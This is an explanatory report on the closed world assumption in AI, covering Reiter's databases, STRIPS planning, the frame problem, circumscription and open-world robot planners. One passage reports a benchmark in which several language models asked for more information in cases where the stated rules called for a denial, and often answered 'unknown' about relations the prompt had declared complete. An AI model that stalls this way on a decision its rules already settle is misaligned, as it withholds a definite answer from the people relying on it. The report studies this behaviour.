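# The closed world assumption in AI, from classical planning to open-ended agents

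## What does it mean to assume a closed world?

The closed world assumption is a convention in logic, databases and artificial intelligence (AI) for handling missing information. In its strict sense, it means that a system treats a statement as false if it cannot derive the statement from its knowledge base, the facts and rules it reasons from. Under the open world assumption, the system treats such a statement as unknown. Raymond Reiter, a computer scientist at the University of British Columbia, stated both assumptions precisely in 1977, but programmers had already relied on the closed world assumption for years.

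Researchers who build planning and learning systems also use the phrase more broadly. Such a system works from a formulation of its task, which specifies what objects there are, what is true of them, what the system can do, what its actions do, and when the task is finished. Assuming a closed world in this sense means treating the formulation as complete. A chess program, a delivery robot and a software agent built on a language model all need a formulation of some kind. A formulation can include all the rules of chess, but nobody has written one that covers everything that can happen in an office.

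### Reading a timetable

In *On Closed World Data Bases*, Reiter (1977) describes an airline database that holds every flight and the cities it connects. A clerk who finds no entry linking Vancouver with Toulouse by Air Canada flight 103 concludes that the flight does not connect them. The database leaves out such negative facts because there are too many of them. An airline with 400 direct routes among 100 cities would have 9,500 negative facts to record and only 400 positive ones. Reiter's 1978 survey, *On Reasoning by Default*, found the same imbalance in the toy worlds of blocks and tables used in early AI programs, where almost every fact a theorem prover needed was of the form "this block does not support that one".

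The rule fits on one line. For every relation P and every named object c (or row of objects, such as a flight and two cities):

*If the database does not entail P(c), conclude not-P(c).*

A database can entail facts that it doesn't list. In another of Reiter's examples, an inventory lists the firm Acme as the supplier of a single part, and a general rule says that every supplier of a part also supplies its subparts. Acme therefore supplies the part's two widgets, although no entry pairs Acme with either of them. Both conclusions still hold under the closed world assumption, which treats a statement as false only if the entries and rules together don't entail it.

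A small table shows how the closed world assumption differs from the open world assumption. It covers four teachers (a, b, c, d) and three students (A, B, C), and has four entries: a teaches A, a teaches B, b teaches B, and c teaches C. If the table is read as closed, a query for teachers who do not teach B returns c and d. The same query returns nobody under the open reading, because the table doesn't prove that any teacher does not teach B. For the open reading to match the closed one across the whole table, the eight missing negative facts would have to be added. Imielinski (1999), in a review of Reiter's paper, called the two readings equally reasonable.

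Whether the closed reading is right depends on what the person who compiled the table knew. Reiter says explicitly that the convention presumes total knowledge of the domain. Suppose the clerk is unsure whether Air Canada flies directly from Vancouver to Chicago. The clerk can't express that uncertainty by leaving the flight out, because the database treats a missing flight as one that doesn't exist.

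Programming languages used a version of the rule before it had a name. In PROLOG and PLANNER, two languages of the early 1970s, a program concludes "not P" if it tries every possible proof of P and they all fail. Clark (1978), in *Negation as Failure*, gave the standard account of this practice. He showed that the negative facts obtained this way all follow from a "completed" database, in which the stated definitions of each relation are the only ones. Negation as failure is slightly weaker than Reiter's rule, because the search for a proof has to end. If a program's only information about P is the rule "P if P", then P has no proof and Reiter's rule gives not-P, but a simple PROLOG interpreter loops forever.

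Conclusions that rest on the closed world assumption are provisional. If someone adds a Toulouse flight to the database, "there is no flight to Toulouse" no longer follows, whereas in ordinary logic an extra premise never removes a conclusion. Logicians later built systems for this kind of reasoning, including default logic and circumscription, which are related to the frame problem.

Designers can also mix the conventions, closing some relations and leaving the rest open. A list of approved deployments may be complete while a log of incidents is not. *ClosureBench* (Belardinelli, Corradini and Leonesi, 2026) tests whether language models apply the right convention. In one case, a software service has passed its unit tests, and a rule lets a service go live if it has passed the tests and has approval. The record doesn't mention approval. The claim that the service may go live is therefore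 "unknown" if the record is open and "false" if it is closed, and the prompt states which. The benchmark poses 320 such scenarios under three conventions: open, closed, and closed only for listed relations. In 192 of them, the right answer depends on the convention. The share of those 192 that a model got right under all three conventions ranged from 18% for Llama 4 Scout to 99% for Llama 4 Maverick, with four models from DeepSeek and Mistral in between. The most common mistake was to answer "unknown" about a relation that the prompt had declared complete. When the task was to approve, deny or ask for more information, three of the better models asked for more information in over a fifth of the cases they should have denied. The scenarios came from templates and the convention was always stated, so these errors are failures to follow a stated rule. The benchmark doesn't test whether models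 can work out from an ordinary document whether it is complete.

### When the rule contradicts itself

Reiter himself pointed out that his rule can contradict the database it is applied to. If a database contains only the statement "P(a) or P(b)", it does not entail P(a), since P(b) alone would make the statement true, so the rule yields not-P(a). By the same reasoning, it yields not-P(b). Together, these two denials contradict the original statement. For example, a system given only "the parcel is at reception or in the mail room" concludes that the parcel is in neither place.

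The closed world rule can make a database inconsistent when a statement offers a choice between positive facts. *Horn* databases, a large class, contain no such statements. Every statement in a Horn database is a plain fact, a rule of the form "if these things hold, then this one thing holds", or a ban on certain things holding together. (Formally, each statement can be written as alternatives joined by "or", at most one of which lacks a "not".) Reiter proved that a consistent Horn database stays consistent after the closed world rule has added all its denials.

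An idea that Reiter credits to Maarten van Emden helps explain why. The idea is to take every combination of facts that would make the database true and keep only the facts common to all of them. For a consistent Horn database, these common facts make the database true by themselves, so everything else can be false at once. For "P(a) or P(b)", the combinations are P(a) alone, P(b) alone, and both. No fact is in all three, and the database is false if neither P(a) nor P(b) is true.

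The Horn condition is sufficient but not necessary for consistency. A database containing "P(a) or P(b)" and the fact P(a) is not Horn, but the rule denies only P(b), so no contradiction arises. Reiter wrote that he knew of no exact characterisation of the databases that stay consistent. The theorem also guarantees only consistency. A timetable that accidentally omits the Chicago flight is still a consistent Horn database, but the rule will wrongly deny that the flight exists.

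### Names and objects

The closed world rule settles statements about things named in the database, but by itself it does not settle how many things there are. Reiter (1981), in *Towards a Logical Reconstruction of Database Theory*, therefore listed two further assumptions. Domain closure is the assumption that only the named objects exist. The unique names assumption is that different names refer to different objects.

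*Unifying Logic and Probability* (Russell, 2015) gives an example in which a system has two facts: William's father is Bill, and Junior's father is Bill. An ordinary database gives the number of Bill's children as exactly two. This is right if different names refer to different people and every child is listed. Without those two assumptions, Bill could have any number of children from one upwards: only one if William and Junior are the same person, or more than two if he has children whom nobody has mentioned.

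Both assumptions save a good deal of writing. The chapter *Equality* in David Poole and Alan Mackworth's AI textbook explains that, without unique names, someone describing n university courses would need n(n−1)/2 separate statements that one course is not another, or 499,500 for a thousand courses. The unique names assumption holds for course numbers, because a registrar ensures that different numbers refer to different courses, but it fails for citations. Russell recalls that in 2002 CiteSeer, a search engine for scientific papers, reported more than 120 distinct books by him and his co-author Peter Norvig. Authors had cited the same few titles with different spellings, punctuation and mistakes, and the software had treated many of the variants as separate works.

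Domain closure failed for nineteenth-century astronomers. Uranus did not move as it should have if the known planets were the only ones, and the discrepancy led them to discover Neptune. A system with domain closure built in could have revised its figures for the known planets indefinitely without being able to propose another planet.

### Five lists that a formulation can treat as complete

In robotics, the broad sense of "closed world" is now the usual one. *Integrating Action Knowledge and LLMs for Task Planning and Situation Handling* (2023), a paper on robot planning, defines the assumption as the agent having complete domain knowledge, and notes that robot planners often rely on it even though robots work in an open world. *Generating Novelty in Open-World Multi-Agent Strategic Board Games* (2025) reports that SAIL-ON, a research programme on novelty, took an even broader view. It counted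 as novel any situation that violates the assumptions in an agent's model of the world, whether or not anyone had stated them, and the paper notes that this covers a very broad space.

The closed world assumption can apply to five lists that a designer treats as complete when formulating a problem: the true facts, the objects, the effects of each action, the causes of change, and the things that count towards success. This grouping is the report's own, and later sections use it.

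Consider a robot that has to carry a parcel from reception to room 214 of an office building. Its designer has given it a map, four actions (drive, open a door, pick up, put down) and the goal of having the parcel on the desk in room 214.

A robot's knowledge base records which doors are locked. It has no entry for the door to the east corridor, so under the strict closed world assumption that door counts as unlocked, and the robot plans a route through it. But a guard locked the door last night, and the knowledge base is missing that fact.

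On another day the door is open, but a painter has left a ladder across the corridor. The map shows walls, doors and furniture, and under domain closure the robot assumes that no other objects exist. The robot can also assume that there are more objects than there really are. If reception's software refers to "parcel 17" and the courier's to "the parcel for Okafor", the unique names assumption makes the robot treat one parcel as two, and it goes back for a second parcel that does not exist.

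Suppose a planner's action "open a door" lists only one effect, that the door is open. One of the doors on the route is a fire door, and opening it also sets off the alarm. A planner that treats the list of effects as complete won't predict this. Treating the list as complete still has a large advantage, because the planner can assume that anything not listed stays the same. STRIPS, the first planner discussed in the next section, depended on this assumption.

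Assuming a closed world can also mean assuming that every possible cause of change has been listed. In the robot's plan, nothing happens except what the robot does. But while it waits for the lift, a helpful colleague takes the parcel off its tray and carries it to the wrong room. The designer may have got the facts, the objects and the effects of the robot's own actions right, but the list of causes didn't include other people.

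Finally, the goal covers only the parcel and the desk, so a robot that sets the parcel on an open laptop and cracks the screen has still achieved it. This omission differs from the other four because better prediction would not fix it. The robot could foresee the cracked screen and still have no reason to put the parcel somewhere else.

A designer can open some of the lists and leave others closed, and "open-world" in a paper's title can mean any such selection. *Hypothesis-driven Model Expansion under Uncertainty for Open-World Robot Planning* (Xiao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents HUME, a planner for household robots. Given an instruction such as "serve a heated chicken burger", HUME uses a language model to guess whatever its own model lacks, such as where a burger might be, whether it is chicken, and what the "+" button on the microwave does. It treats most of these guesses as hypotheses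 to check along the way. This opens the lists of facts, objects and effects. The list of causes of change stays closed, because in the formal problem the world changes only when the robot acts. The list of conditions for success also stays closed, because it includes only what the instruction mentions.

### An unknown value and a missing possibility

Suppose the designer now switches the office robot to the open world assumption. The east door has no entry, so the robot treats its status as unknown and can drive up and try the handle before committing to a route. This solves the problem of the locked door, but not that of the fire alarm if the formulation has no term for alarms. A formulation's *modelled world* is everything it can represent. The ringing of the alarm is an *unmodelled event*, meaning that it happens but the robot has no way to represent it.

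Databases have long been able to represent unknown values. *Relational Theories with Null Values and Non-Herbrand Stable Models* adapts one of Reiter's own examples, in which an unknown supplier, written ω, supplies a certain part. The name ω is exempt from the unique names assumption, so it may refer to Acme, a firm called Foo, or neither. The theory has three models, one for each case. A user does not know which case is the actual one, but the theory includes all three from the start, and one further fact would determine which is correct.

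A robot that has no term for alarms is in a condition economists and logicians call unawareness. Schipper (2013), in *Preference-Based Unawareness*, describes it as a lack of conception, whereas ordinary ignorance is a lack of information. His model contains several state spaces, each containing the situations that a particular vocabulary can tell apart, and some vocabularies are richer than others. An event is true in some states and false in others, but in a space whose vocabulary is too poor, neither the event nor its negation can be expressed. A robot without a term for alarms therefore cannot represent that the alarm will ring or that it will stay silent. The closed world assumption would make "the alarm will ring" false and the open world assumption would make it unknown, but the robot has no such statement for either assumption to apply to.

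## How did STRIPS close the world, and what did that make possible?

To plan two actions in a row, a robot needs to know what the first one leaves unchanged as well as what it changes. The office robot can drive to room 214 and put the parcel on the desk only if the parcel is still on its tray after the drive. A human courier would assume that the parcel stays there, but a program that reasons by logic needs a premise to conclude it.

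### Two thousand statements that nothing happened

The *situation calculus* is a way of describing action and change in ordinary logic. *Some Philosophical Problems from the Standpoint of Artificial Intelligence* (McCarthy and Hayes, 1969) gave the basic account. A situation is the complete state of the universe at an instant. It is too large to describe in full, so a program works with separate facts about it. A *fluent* is a fact that can change from one situation to the next, such as where a person is. The function *result*(p, a, s) gives the situation that follows when person p does action a in situation s. Under one of the paper's axioms, if a person is at a safe in situation s and has a key that fits it, the safe is open in the situation that results from using the key.

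McCarthy and Hayes ran into difficulty when they tried to prove that one person could start a conversation with another by looking up their number in the phone book and dialling it. They assumed that the caller has a phone book and a telephone, that the other person is listed and at home, that looking up a listed number tells the caller what it is, and that dialling the number of someone at home starts a conversation. These seemingly sufficient premises don't prove that the conversation starts, because they don't rule out that the caller lost the telephone, or that the other person left home, during the lookup. McCarthy and Hayes repaired the proof by adding to the axiom about phone books that telephones and people stay where they are, and called such additions "quite ad hoc".

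Such statements are called *frame axioms*. With m fluents and n actions, a designer may have to write up to m × n of them. A simple robot with 20 actions and 100 fluents would need up to 2,000, most of them as obvious as "opening a door does not move the parcel". The *frame problem* is the problem of describing what an action changes without listing everything it leaves unchanged.

The axioms take work to use as well as to write. Lee, Tannock and Sims Williams (1993) point out in *Logic-based reasoning about actions and plans in artificial intelligence* that a theorem prover has to apply them after every action, so most steps of a proof confirm that something has not changed. A ten-step plan over 100 fluents can require about a thousand such confirmations, not counting those for plans that the program tries and abandons.

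McCarthy and Hayes sketched a solution in the same paper. A designer could declare a set of fluents, state which of them each action changes, and assume the rest stay the same, much as setting one variable in a computer program leaves the others alone. They did not develop the idea, but two years later STRIPS, a planner built for a robot, relied on a very similar one.

### Copy, delete, add

The planner was STRIPS, the Stanford Research Institute Problem Solver. Cordell Green, a colleague of its designers, had already used the situation calculus and a theorem prover to plan for the institute's robot, and had run into the frame problem. Logicians later found ways to state "everything else stays the same" within logic, but none existed in 1971. "There were no default logic or circumscription theories to appeal to," Fikes and Nilsson (1993) recalled in *STRIPS, a retrospective*, "and we did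 not invent them."

Fikes and Nilsson (1971), in *STRIPS*, moved the question of what an action leaves unchanged out of the logic. STRIPS uses a theorem prover only within a single state, to check whether the goal holds and whether an action can start. A separate procedure moves from one state to the next, using a description of each action called an *operator*, which consists of preconditions, a delete list and an add list.

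Suppose the office robot can push a parcel p through a door d from room x to room y. Brachman and Levesque (2005) teach STRIPS with an operator of this kind. Here is a version for the office:

- **Preconditions:** In(robot, x), In(p, x), Connects(d, x, y), Open(d)
- **Delete list:** In(robot, x), In(p, x)
- **Add list:** In(robot, y), In(p, y)

To apply it, the planner first replaces p with parcel17, d with door214, x with corridor and y with room214. It checks that all four preconditions hold in the current state. Then it copies the state, removes everything on the delete list and inserts everything on the add list.

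| Fact | In the state before? | In the state after? |
|---|---|---|
| In(robot, corridor) | yes | no |
| In(parcel17, corridor) | yes | no |
| In(robot, room214) | no | yes |
| In(parcel17, room214) | no | yes |
| Connects(door214, corridor, room214) | yes | yes |
| Open(door214) | yes | yes |
| In(trolley, corridor) | yes | yes |

The last three facts survive because they appear in neither list. In their retrospective, Fikes and Nilsson call the rule that an operator affects only what is in its lists the *STRIPS assumption*. A designer could add a thousand facts about trolleys and desks without changing the operator. Twenty operators of this size have a total of 80 entries in their add and delete lists, whereas the same operators could need up to 2,000 frame axioms.

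McCarthy (1985), in *Formalization of STRIPS in Situation Calculus*, later wrote the whole rule as a single axiom. For any action whose precondition holds:

*A statement is in the database after the action if and only if the action adds it, or it was there before and the action does not delete it.*

The axiom is about the database, which can be wrong. For example, if door 214 has a spring and swings shut behind the robot, Open(d) belongs on the delete list. If the designer forgets it, the planner will treat the door as open in every later state and may plan a return trip through a closed door.

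STRIPS searches for a plan by identifying what is missing from a proof of the goal. If the goal is In(parcel17, room214), the theorem prover tries to prove it in the initial state and fails. The unfinished proof shows which fact would complete it, and STRIPS looks for an operator with that fact on its add list. Pushing the parcel through door 214 is one such operator, so its preconditions become the next goals. Once the prover can establish them, STRIPS applies the operator and returns to the original goal in the new state. Fikes and Nilsson took this strategy from an earlier program, the General Problem Solver.

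They tested it on a model of a corridor and four rooms, with three boxes and a light switch, described by about 30 formulas. STRIPS found plans to push the boxes together, to go to another room, and to turn on the light, which required standing on a box to reach the switch. The plans had four, five and six actions, and every operator STRIPS applied during the three searches ended up in the plan. In the light-switch plan, the robot unnecessarily climbs onto the box and off again before pushing it to the switch and climbing back on. The real robot could neither climb boxes nor work switches. Green's planner had failed to solve a similar problem with three boxes.

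The STRIPS assumption also saved memory. A search has to keep many possible states at once, and copying hundreds of formulas for each would have been impractical. Most formulas describe walls, doors and other things that no action alters, so STRIPS stored them once and kept two short lists for each state, recording how it differed from the initial state.

### Unchanged is not the same as false

The STRIPS assumption determines what happens to a fact between one state and the next, while the strict closed world assumption determines what is false within a single state. The two are easy to confuse because textbooks usually introduce them together.

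The original STRIPS made only the first of these assumptions. Its states were sets of formulas in first-order logic, which could include general rules such as "an object in one place is not in a different place". A theorem prover called QA3.5 derived their consequences. When an operator deleted a formula, it removed the formula from the state without making it false. The prover could show it was false only if something else in the state implied that. In the example above, In(parcel17, corridor) is false after the push because the parcel is now in room 214 and, under a general rule, cannot be in two places.

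Suppose the state contains no fact about whether the door to the east corridor is open. The 1971 program can prove neither that it is open nor that it is shut, so it can't use any operator that requires either. After the robot has pushed a parcel somewhere else, the door's status is still missing. A planner with the closed world assumption would conclude from the start that the door is shut. (In the previous section the same door counted as unlocked, because that robot's knowledge base recorded which doors were locked.)

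Later planners adopted both assumptions, along with a simpler kind of state. Foo, Peppas and Zhang, in *Action Invariants and System Constraints in STRIPS*, describe the version that became standard. A state is a set of *atoms*, plain facts such as In(robot, corridor), with no general rules and no "or". These planners also make the unique names assumption, and they treat any atom missing from the set as false. Every state is therefore complete, because each atom is either true or false in it. Designers had to find substitutes for some of the logic they had given up. In a toy world of stacked blocks, for example, the atom clear(a) replaces the separate facts that b is not on a, that c is not on a, and so on.

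With states of this kind, the planner can test a precondition by checking whether its atoms are in the set, without a theorem prover. In the 1971 experiments, proofs had taken between 73% and 85% of the computing time. The prover also had to stop after a fixed amount of effort, because a search for a proof in first-order logic may never end.

Complete states are also far fewer than incomplete ones. With 30 atoms, each either true or false, there are 2^30 complete states, or about 1.07 billion. A planner that also represents missing information needs a third value, "unknown", for each atom. This gives 3^30 states of partial knowledge, about 206 trillion, or roughly 190,000 times as many. Three values per atom still can't represent the fact that the parcel is either at reception or in the mail room, so planners that handle such facts need richer representations.

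*A Gentle Introduction to Epistemic Planning* (2017) states the general result that any finite set of STRIPS operators determines a state-transition system. This system is in effect a map, with a point for every possible state and an arrow for every action that leads from one state to another. Planning becomes a search for a path on the map. Before the robot moves, a program can compare paths, find the shortest, or prove that none exists. A proof that no path exists depends on the map being complete, because a single missing action could provide one.

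### When the computed state can be trusted

Fikes and Nilsson later described their treatment of the frame problem as "vague and flawed" and credited Vladimir Lifschitz with making it precise in his 1987 paper *On the Semantics of STRIPS*. Lifschitz asked under what conditions the database STRIPS computes is true of the state the actions actually produce.

Adding a true statement to a STRIPS database can later make the database inconsistent. Suppose that, before the push, someone adds "no parcel is in room 214" to the office robot's database. The statement is true at the time, but it isn't on the operator's delete list, so it remains after the push adds In(parcel17, room214). The two statements contradict each other, and classical logic can prove anything from a contradiction, including that every goal has already been achieved. McCarthy, who credits the point to Lifschitz, considers this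 instability a defect of any system that updates its database by means other than deduction.

A longer delete list is no cure. "The parcel is in the corridor or the building is on fire" is also true before the push and false afterwards, and there are infinitely many sentences like it. Lifschitz's remedy was to treat atoms differently from everything else. The database may contain a more complex sentence only if that sentence is true in every possible state, as "an object is in only one place" is. An operator is then *sound* if, whenever its preconditions hold:

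- the robot can carry out the action;
- every atom that was true before, and is not on the delete list, is still true afterwards;
- everything on the add list is true afterwards.

If the initial database is true and every operator is sound, the database computed for any plan is true of the state that the plan produces. The proof is by induction on the plan's actions, because each sound operator turns a true database into another true database.

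Abdulaziz and Lammich have since checked a version of this theorem by computer in *Semantics of AI Planning Languages*. Their proof, in the section *Theory Lifschitz_Consistency*, covers databases made up only of atoms and explicitly closes the world by adding the negation of every missing atom. This requires stricter conditions on operators, because an atom that was false before and is not on the add list must also stay false.

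The difference matters for the fire door from the previous section, which sets off an alarm. Suppose the robot's vocabulary includes the atom Ringing(alarm), but the operator for opening doors leaves it off the add list. The operator is still sound by Lifschitz's conditions, because the database is missing a fact but contains nothing false. Once the planner closes the world, it infers from the missing fact that the alarm is silent, which is false, so the same operator is unsound. Closing the list of facts therefore makes gaps in the list of effects more dangerous. If the vocabulary has no atom for the alarm, the operator is sound whether or not the world is closed, because soundness depends only on facts that the vocabulary can express.

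### The classical planning problem

Researchers came to call the kind of problem STRIPS addressed "classical planning". The standard textbook, *Automated Planning: Theory and Practice* (2004) by Malik Ghallab, Dana Nau and Paolo Traverso, defines it by eight assumptions.

| Assumption | What it means for the parcel robot |
|---|---|
| Finite | There is a limited number of possible situations. |
| Fully observable | The robot knows which situation it is in. |
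| Deterministic | Each action has one possible outcome: a push never fails. |
| Static | Nothing changes unless the robot acts. |
| Restricted goals | Only the final state counts, not what happens on the way. |
| Sequential plans | A plan is a list of actions, one after another. |
| Implicit time | Actions take no time. |
| Offline planning | The situation doesn't change while the robot is planning. |

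Researchers have relaxed each of these eight assumptions, often one at a time, and much of the later work on planning came from doing so. But all eight describe the formal system, so a planning problem can satisfy every one of them and still describe the office poorly.

Since 1998, most researchers have written such problems in the Planning Domain Definition Language, or PDDL, which Drew McDermott and colleagues designed for the first international planning competition. Its basic subset is STRIPS with atoms. As *Introduction to AI Planning* (2024) explains, atoms that an operator doesn't mention keep their values. A PDDL description contains nearly all of the five lists from the previous section, with a section for the objects, one for the facts that are true at the start, one for the goal, and an effect clause for each action. Basic PDDL has no section for causes, because the robot's actions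 are the only causes. In version 2.2, from 2004, a designer can also state that a fact will change at a set time, such as the front door locking at 18:00, but still has to know about each such event in advance.

A shared language let different groups run their planners on the same problems and compare them fairly, but it did not ensure that a plan would work in the real world. *Metaphysics of Planning Domain Descriptions* shows that simple ways of abstracting a solvable real problem into a STRIPS-like language can produce a model with no solution, or one whose solutions are wrong for the real problem. The parcel operator could allow such an error because it records which room the parcel is in but not where in the room. A parcel left just inside the doorway of room 214 counts as delivered, and the model still treats the doorway as clear for the next parcel.

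### Shakey and the world that didn't match

STRIPS planned for Shakey, a real robot on wheels with a television camera, a range-finder and touch-sensitive feelers. Its builders made its surroundings as close to a closed world as they could, with rooms, walls, doorways and large boxes. Fikes and Nilsson report that, even there, the state after an action often differed from the one the planner had predicted, because the robot's model, its motors and wheels, or both were inadequate.

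The researchers did not expect the planner to deal with this. Their 1971 paper distinguishes an operator, which changes the model, from the routine that actually moves the robot. In August 1971, Fikes had a paper at a congress in Ljubljana on monitoring the plans that STRIPS produced. The next month, at the London conference where the researchers presented STRIPS, their colleague John Munson presented *Robot Planning, Execution, and Monitoring in an Uncertain Environment*. Few people had worked on this problem, since most research on problem solving had dealt with chess, puzzles and theorems, where a move does what the rules specify.

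PLANEX, the monitor that came out of this work, doesn't require the world to match the predicted state exactly, because most facts in that state don't affect the rest of the plan. For each point in a plan, the system computes a *kernel*, the set of facts that must be true there for the remaining steps to succeed. It does this by tracing the goal and each step's preconditions back to the point where the plan should have made them true.

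For example, a plan might have two steps: push the parcel from reception into the corridor, then from the corridor into room 214. The final kernel is the goal that the parcel be in room 214. The kernel before the second push requires the robot and the parcel to be in the corridor and door 214 to be open. The kernel before the first push requires the robot and the parcel to be in reception and both doors to be open. After each action, the monitor checks the kernels from last to first and continues the plan from the first one it finds to be true.

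If a colleague has already carried the parcel to room 214, the goal holds and the robot stops. If the first push failed and the parcel is still in reception, the robot repeats it. If someone has taken the parcel to room 212, no kernel holds, and the system makes a new plan from the current state. The planner's model includes no colleagues, and in it nothing moves unless the robot moves it. The monitor can still handle these changes because it needs only the parcel's current location, which the model can represent.

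It has nothing comparable for the painter's ladder across the corridor. The robot and the parcel are in the corridor and door 214 is open, so the kernel for the second push holds. If the robot pushes and the parcel doesn't move, the kernel still holds, so the robot follows the rule and pushes again. Fikes and Nilsson note in their retrospective that the monitor also doesn't allow for sensor error when a required fact appears to be false, or gather more data when it can't determine whether the fact is true.

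## Was the frame problem solved?

In STRIPS, the rule "everything else stays the same" was part of a procedure, so nobody could use it as a premise in a proof. Logicians wanted to state the rule in logic, but its exceptions make this hard in classical logic. *The Frame Problem*, Murray Shanahan's entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the example of moving an object, which normally leaves its colour unchanged but not if the object is moved into a pot of paint. If a classical theory contains "moving an object never changes its colour", adding this exception makes the theory contradictory, and nobody can list all such exceptions in advance.

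### Assuming that nothing else has changed

Reiter's answer, in 1980, was *default logic*. It adds rules called defaults, which a program may apply only if the result is consistent with everything else it has concluded. For the frame problem, he proposed the *frame default*:

*If x has a property before an action, and it is consistent to assume that x still has it afterwards, conclude that x still has it.*

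Lifschitz, in *The Dramatic True Story of the Frame Default*, explains this with an example. Alice is in a room, Bob and Carol are outside, and Bob enters. An ordinary axiom, that anyone who enters is in the room afterwards, implies that Bob is now in the room. It doesn't determine whether Alice is still there, but the frame default implies that she is. A matching default for absence implies that Carol is still outside. That default doesn't apply to Bob, because the axiom already implies that he is in the room.

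Two years earlier, Reiter had discussed the frame default and the closed world assumption together as two kinds of default reasoning. In both, a program draws a conclusion because it has no proof of the opposite. With the frame default, it concludes that something has stayed the same because it has no proof that it changed.

The definition of a default looks circular, since whether a program may apply one depends on its other conclusions, some of which also come from defaults. Reiter dealt with this by testing candidate sets of conclusions. A set E is an *extension* of the theory if it contains exactly what can be derived from the axioms using ordinary logic and the defaults whose assumptions are consistent with E.

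A theory can have several extensions. *Default Reasoning, Nonmonotonic Logics, and the Frame Problem* (Hanks and McDermott, 1986) gives the example of Richard Nixon, who was both a Quaker and a Republican. Suppose Quakers are pacifists by default and Republicans are non-pacifists by default. Nixon is a pacifist in one extension and not in the other. A cautious program accepts only what is true in every extension, so it draws no conclusion about whether he was a pacifist.

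### Why there is no bridge

In the same year, McCarthy proposed a different method, called *circumscription*, and explained it with a well-known puzzle. Three missionaries and three cannibals have to cross a river in a rowboat that seats two. If the cannibals outnumber the missionaries on either bank, the cannibals eat them. AI researchers usually represented each state of the puzzle by the numbers of missionaries, cannibals and boats on the starting bank, so the puzzle starts at 331 and ends at 000. Only 32 combinations of these numbers are possible, and one solution takes eleven crossings.

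McCarthy wanted to know what justifies replacing the English puzzle with those three numbers. In the *Missionaries and Cannibals* section of his 1980 paper, he imagines a solver who suggests walking half a mile upstream and crossing by a bridge. When someone objects that the puzzle mentions no bridge, the solver replies that it doesn't rule one out either. He then proposes a helicopter and a winged horse. When told the solution, he objects that the boat might have a leak or no oars, or that a sea monster might swallow it. The puzzle's wording excludes none of this, and no list of exclusions would be long enough.

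Circumscribing a kind of thing means conjecturing that its only examples are those whose existence follows from the known facts. Nothing in the puzzle or in common knowledge implies a bridge at this spot, so the program conjectures that there isn't one. The same reasoning seems to remove the oars, which the puzzle doesn't mention either. McCarthy avoids this by circumscribing obstacles instead of equipment. As common knowledge has it, people can cross a river in a boat unless something is wrong with the boat or something else prevents it. The facts don't imply any such obstacle, so the program conjectures that there is none, which rules out the leak, the missing oars and the monster at once. The drawback is that the program's language must treat "something wrong with the boat" as a kind of thing that can exist. If someone later mentions a bridge or a leak, the program withdraws the corresponding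 conjecture.

Circumscription keeps only the models in which as few things as possible have the chosen property. This avoids the contradiction that Reiter found in his closed world rule. Given only "the parcel is at reception or in the mail room", circumscribing the parcel's locations leaves two models, one with the parcel at reception and the other with it in the mail room. The program infers that the parcel is in exactly one of the two places, whereas the closed world rule put it in neither.

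McCarthy did not think the conjectures were safe outside puzzles. In a puzzle, a convention guarantees there are no extra objects, but "in life it is a rule of conjecture". Someone standing on a real river bank would treat the absence of a bridge as a hypothesis. He also rejected the suggestion that the solver should give a bridge a low probability. People settle on the normal reading of the puzzle before bridges or sea monsters have occurred to them, so they do not yet have a list of possibilities to assign probabilities to.

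### The gun that unloads itself

McCarthy later applied circumscription to the frame problem itself. He introduced the idea of a fact being *abnormal* with respect to an event, meaning that something about the event stops the fact from being true. His general axiom was:

*If a fact is true before an event, and is not abnormal with respect to that event, it is true afterwards.*

A program would then circumscribe abnormality, assuming as little of it as the other axioms allow. McCarthy hoped this would give the right results for blocks that a robot can move and paint, so that painting one block would leave every block where it was.

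Steve Hanks and Drew McDermott, of Yale University, tested the idea on a simpler case, now known as the Yale shooting scenario. Someone loads a gun, waits, and then shoots a person with it. Besides McCarthy's axiom, the theory has three others:

- The person is alive at the start.
- After someone loads the gun, it is loaded.
- If the gun is loaded when someone shoots, the person is dead afterwards, and being alive is abnormal with respect to that shot.

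No axiom gives waiting any effect, so the gun should stay loaded and the person should die. But a second course of events also satisfies the axioms.

| Situation | Intended model | Unintended model |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | alive | alive |
| After loading | alive, gun loaded | alive, gun loaded |
| After waiting | alive, gun loaded | alive, gun not loaded |
| After shooting | dead | alive |
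| The one abnormality | being alive, when someone shoots | being loaded, during the wait |

A program reaches the unintended model if it reasons backward from the shot. It assumes by default that the shot doesn't change whether the person is alive, so the person survives. The gun therefore can't have been loaded when someone fired it. But it was loaded before the wait, so it must have become unloaded during the wait. The program has accepted an abnormality during the wait and avoided the one at the shot.

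Every model of the axioms has at least one abnormality, and each of these two has exactly one. Circumscription rules out a model only if another model's abnormalities are a proper subset of its own. Neither of these two models' sets of abnormalities contains the other, so both models remain. A program can conclude only what is true in both, which is that the person is alive up to the shot and either dead or alive after it. Hanks and McDermott got the same result when they replaced circumscription with a default that assumes facts are not abnormal.

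Yoav Shoham proposed preferring the model in which abnormalities occur as late as possible. This selects the intended model, where the abnormality occurs at the shot and not during the wait. Hanks and McDermott accepted that this handles their scenario, but noted that if several years passed before the shot, one could reasonably expect the gun to be unloaded. They mainly objected that researchers were choosing a rule for minimising abnormality because it gave an answer they already had. They thought circumscription then explained very little, because the real theory was the researchers' reason for preferring one model.

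### Naming the causes

Several researchers instead returned to classical logic. In 1987, Andrew Haas proposed a method that Schubert (1990) called *explanation closure* in *Monotonic Solution of the Frame Problem in the Situation Calculus*. Its axioms list the possible causes of each kind of change. For example, if a robot was holding an object and no longer is, it must have put the object down or dropped it. Walking across the room is neither of these, so a robot that does so is still holding the object afterward. This one axiom covers every action other than putting down and dropping, so those actions don't need separate frame axioms about holding.

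Explanation closure can also leave unknown facts undecided where defaults would decide them. Suppose a robot drops a cup that will break if it is fragile, and nobody knows whether it is. A program that minimises change concludes that the cup is unbroken, and therefore that it isn't fragile. Schubert would add only the axiom that if an object breaks, the robot dropped it. This leaves open whether the cup broke. If the cup was whole before an unknown action and broken after it, a program with this axiom can infer that the robot dropped it.

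Reiter combined explanation closure with the ordinary effects of actions in 1991, in what he called a *successor state axiom*. For the room, it is:

*x is in the room after an action if and only if the action was x entering, or x was already in the room and the action was not x leaving.*

Brachman and Levesque (2005), in *Actions*, derive such axioms in two steps. A designer first writes down the effects: entering puts x in the room, and leaving takes x out. The designer then makes a "completeness assumption", that these are the only actions that change whether x is in the room. It follows that anyone who has come to be in the room entered it, and anyone who has ceased to be there left. The four statements together are equivalent to the axiom, given that no action is both an entering and a leaving by the same person and that actions with different names are different actions. For any fluent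 F, the general form is:

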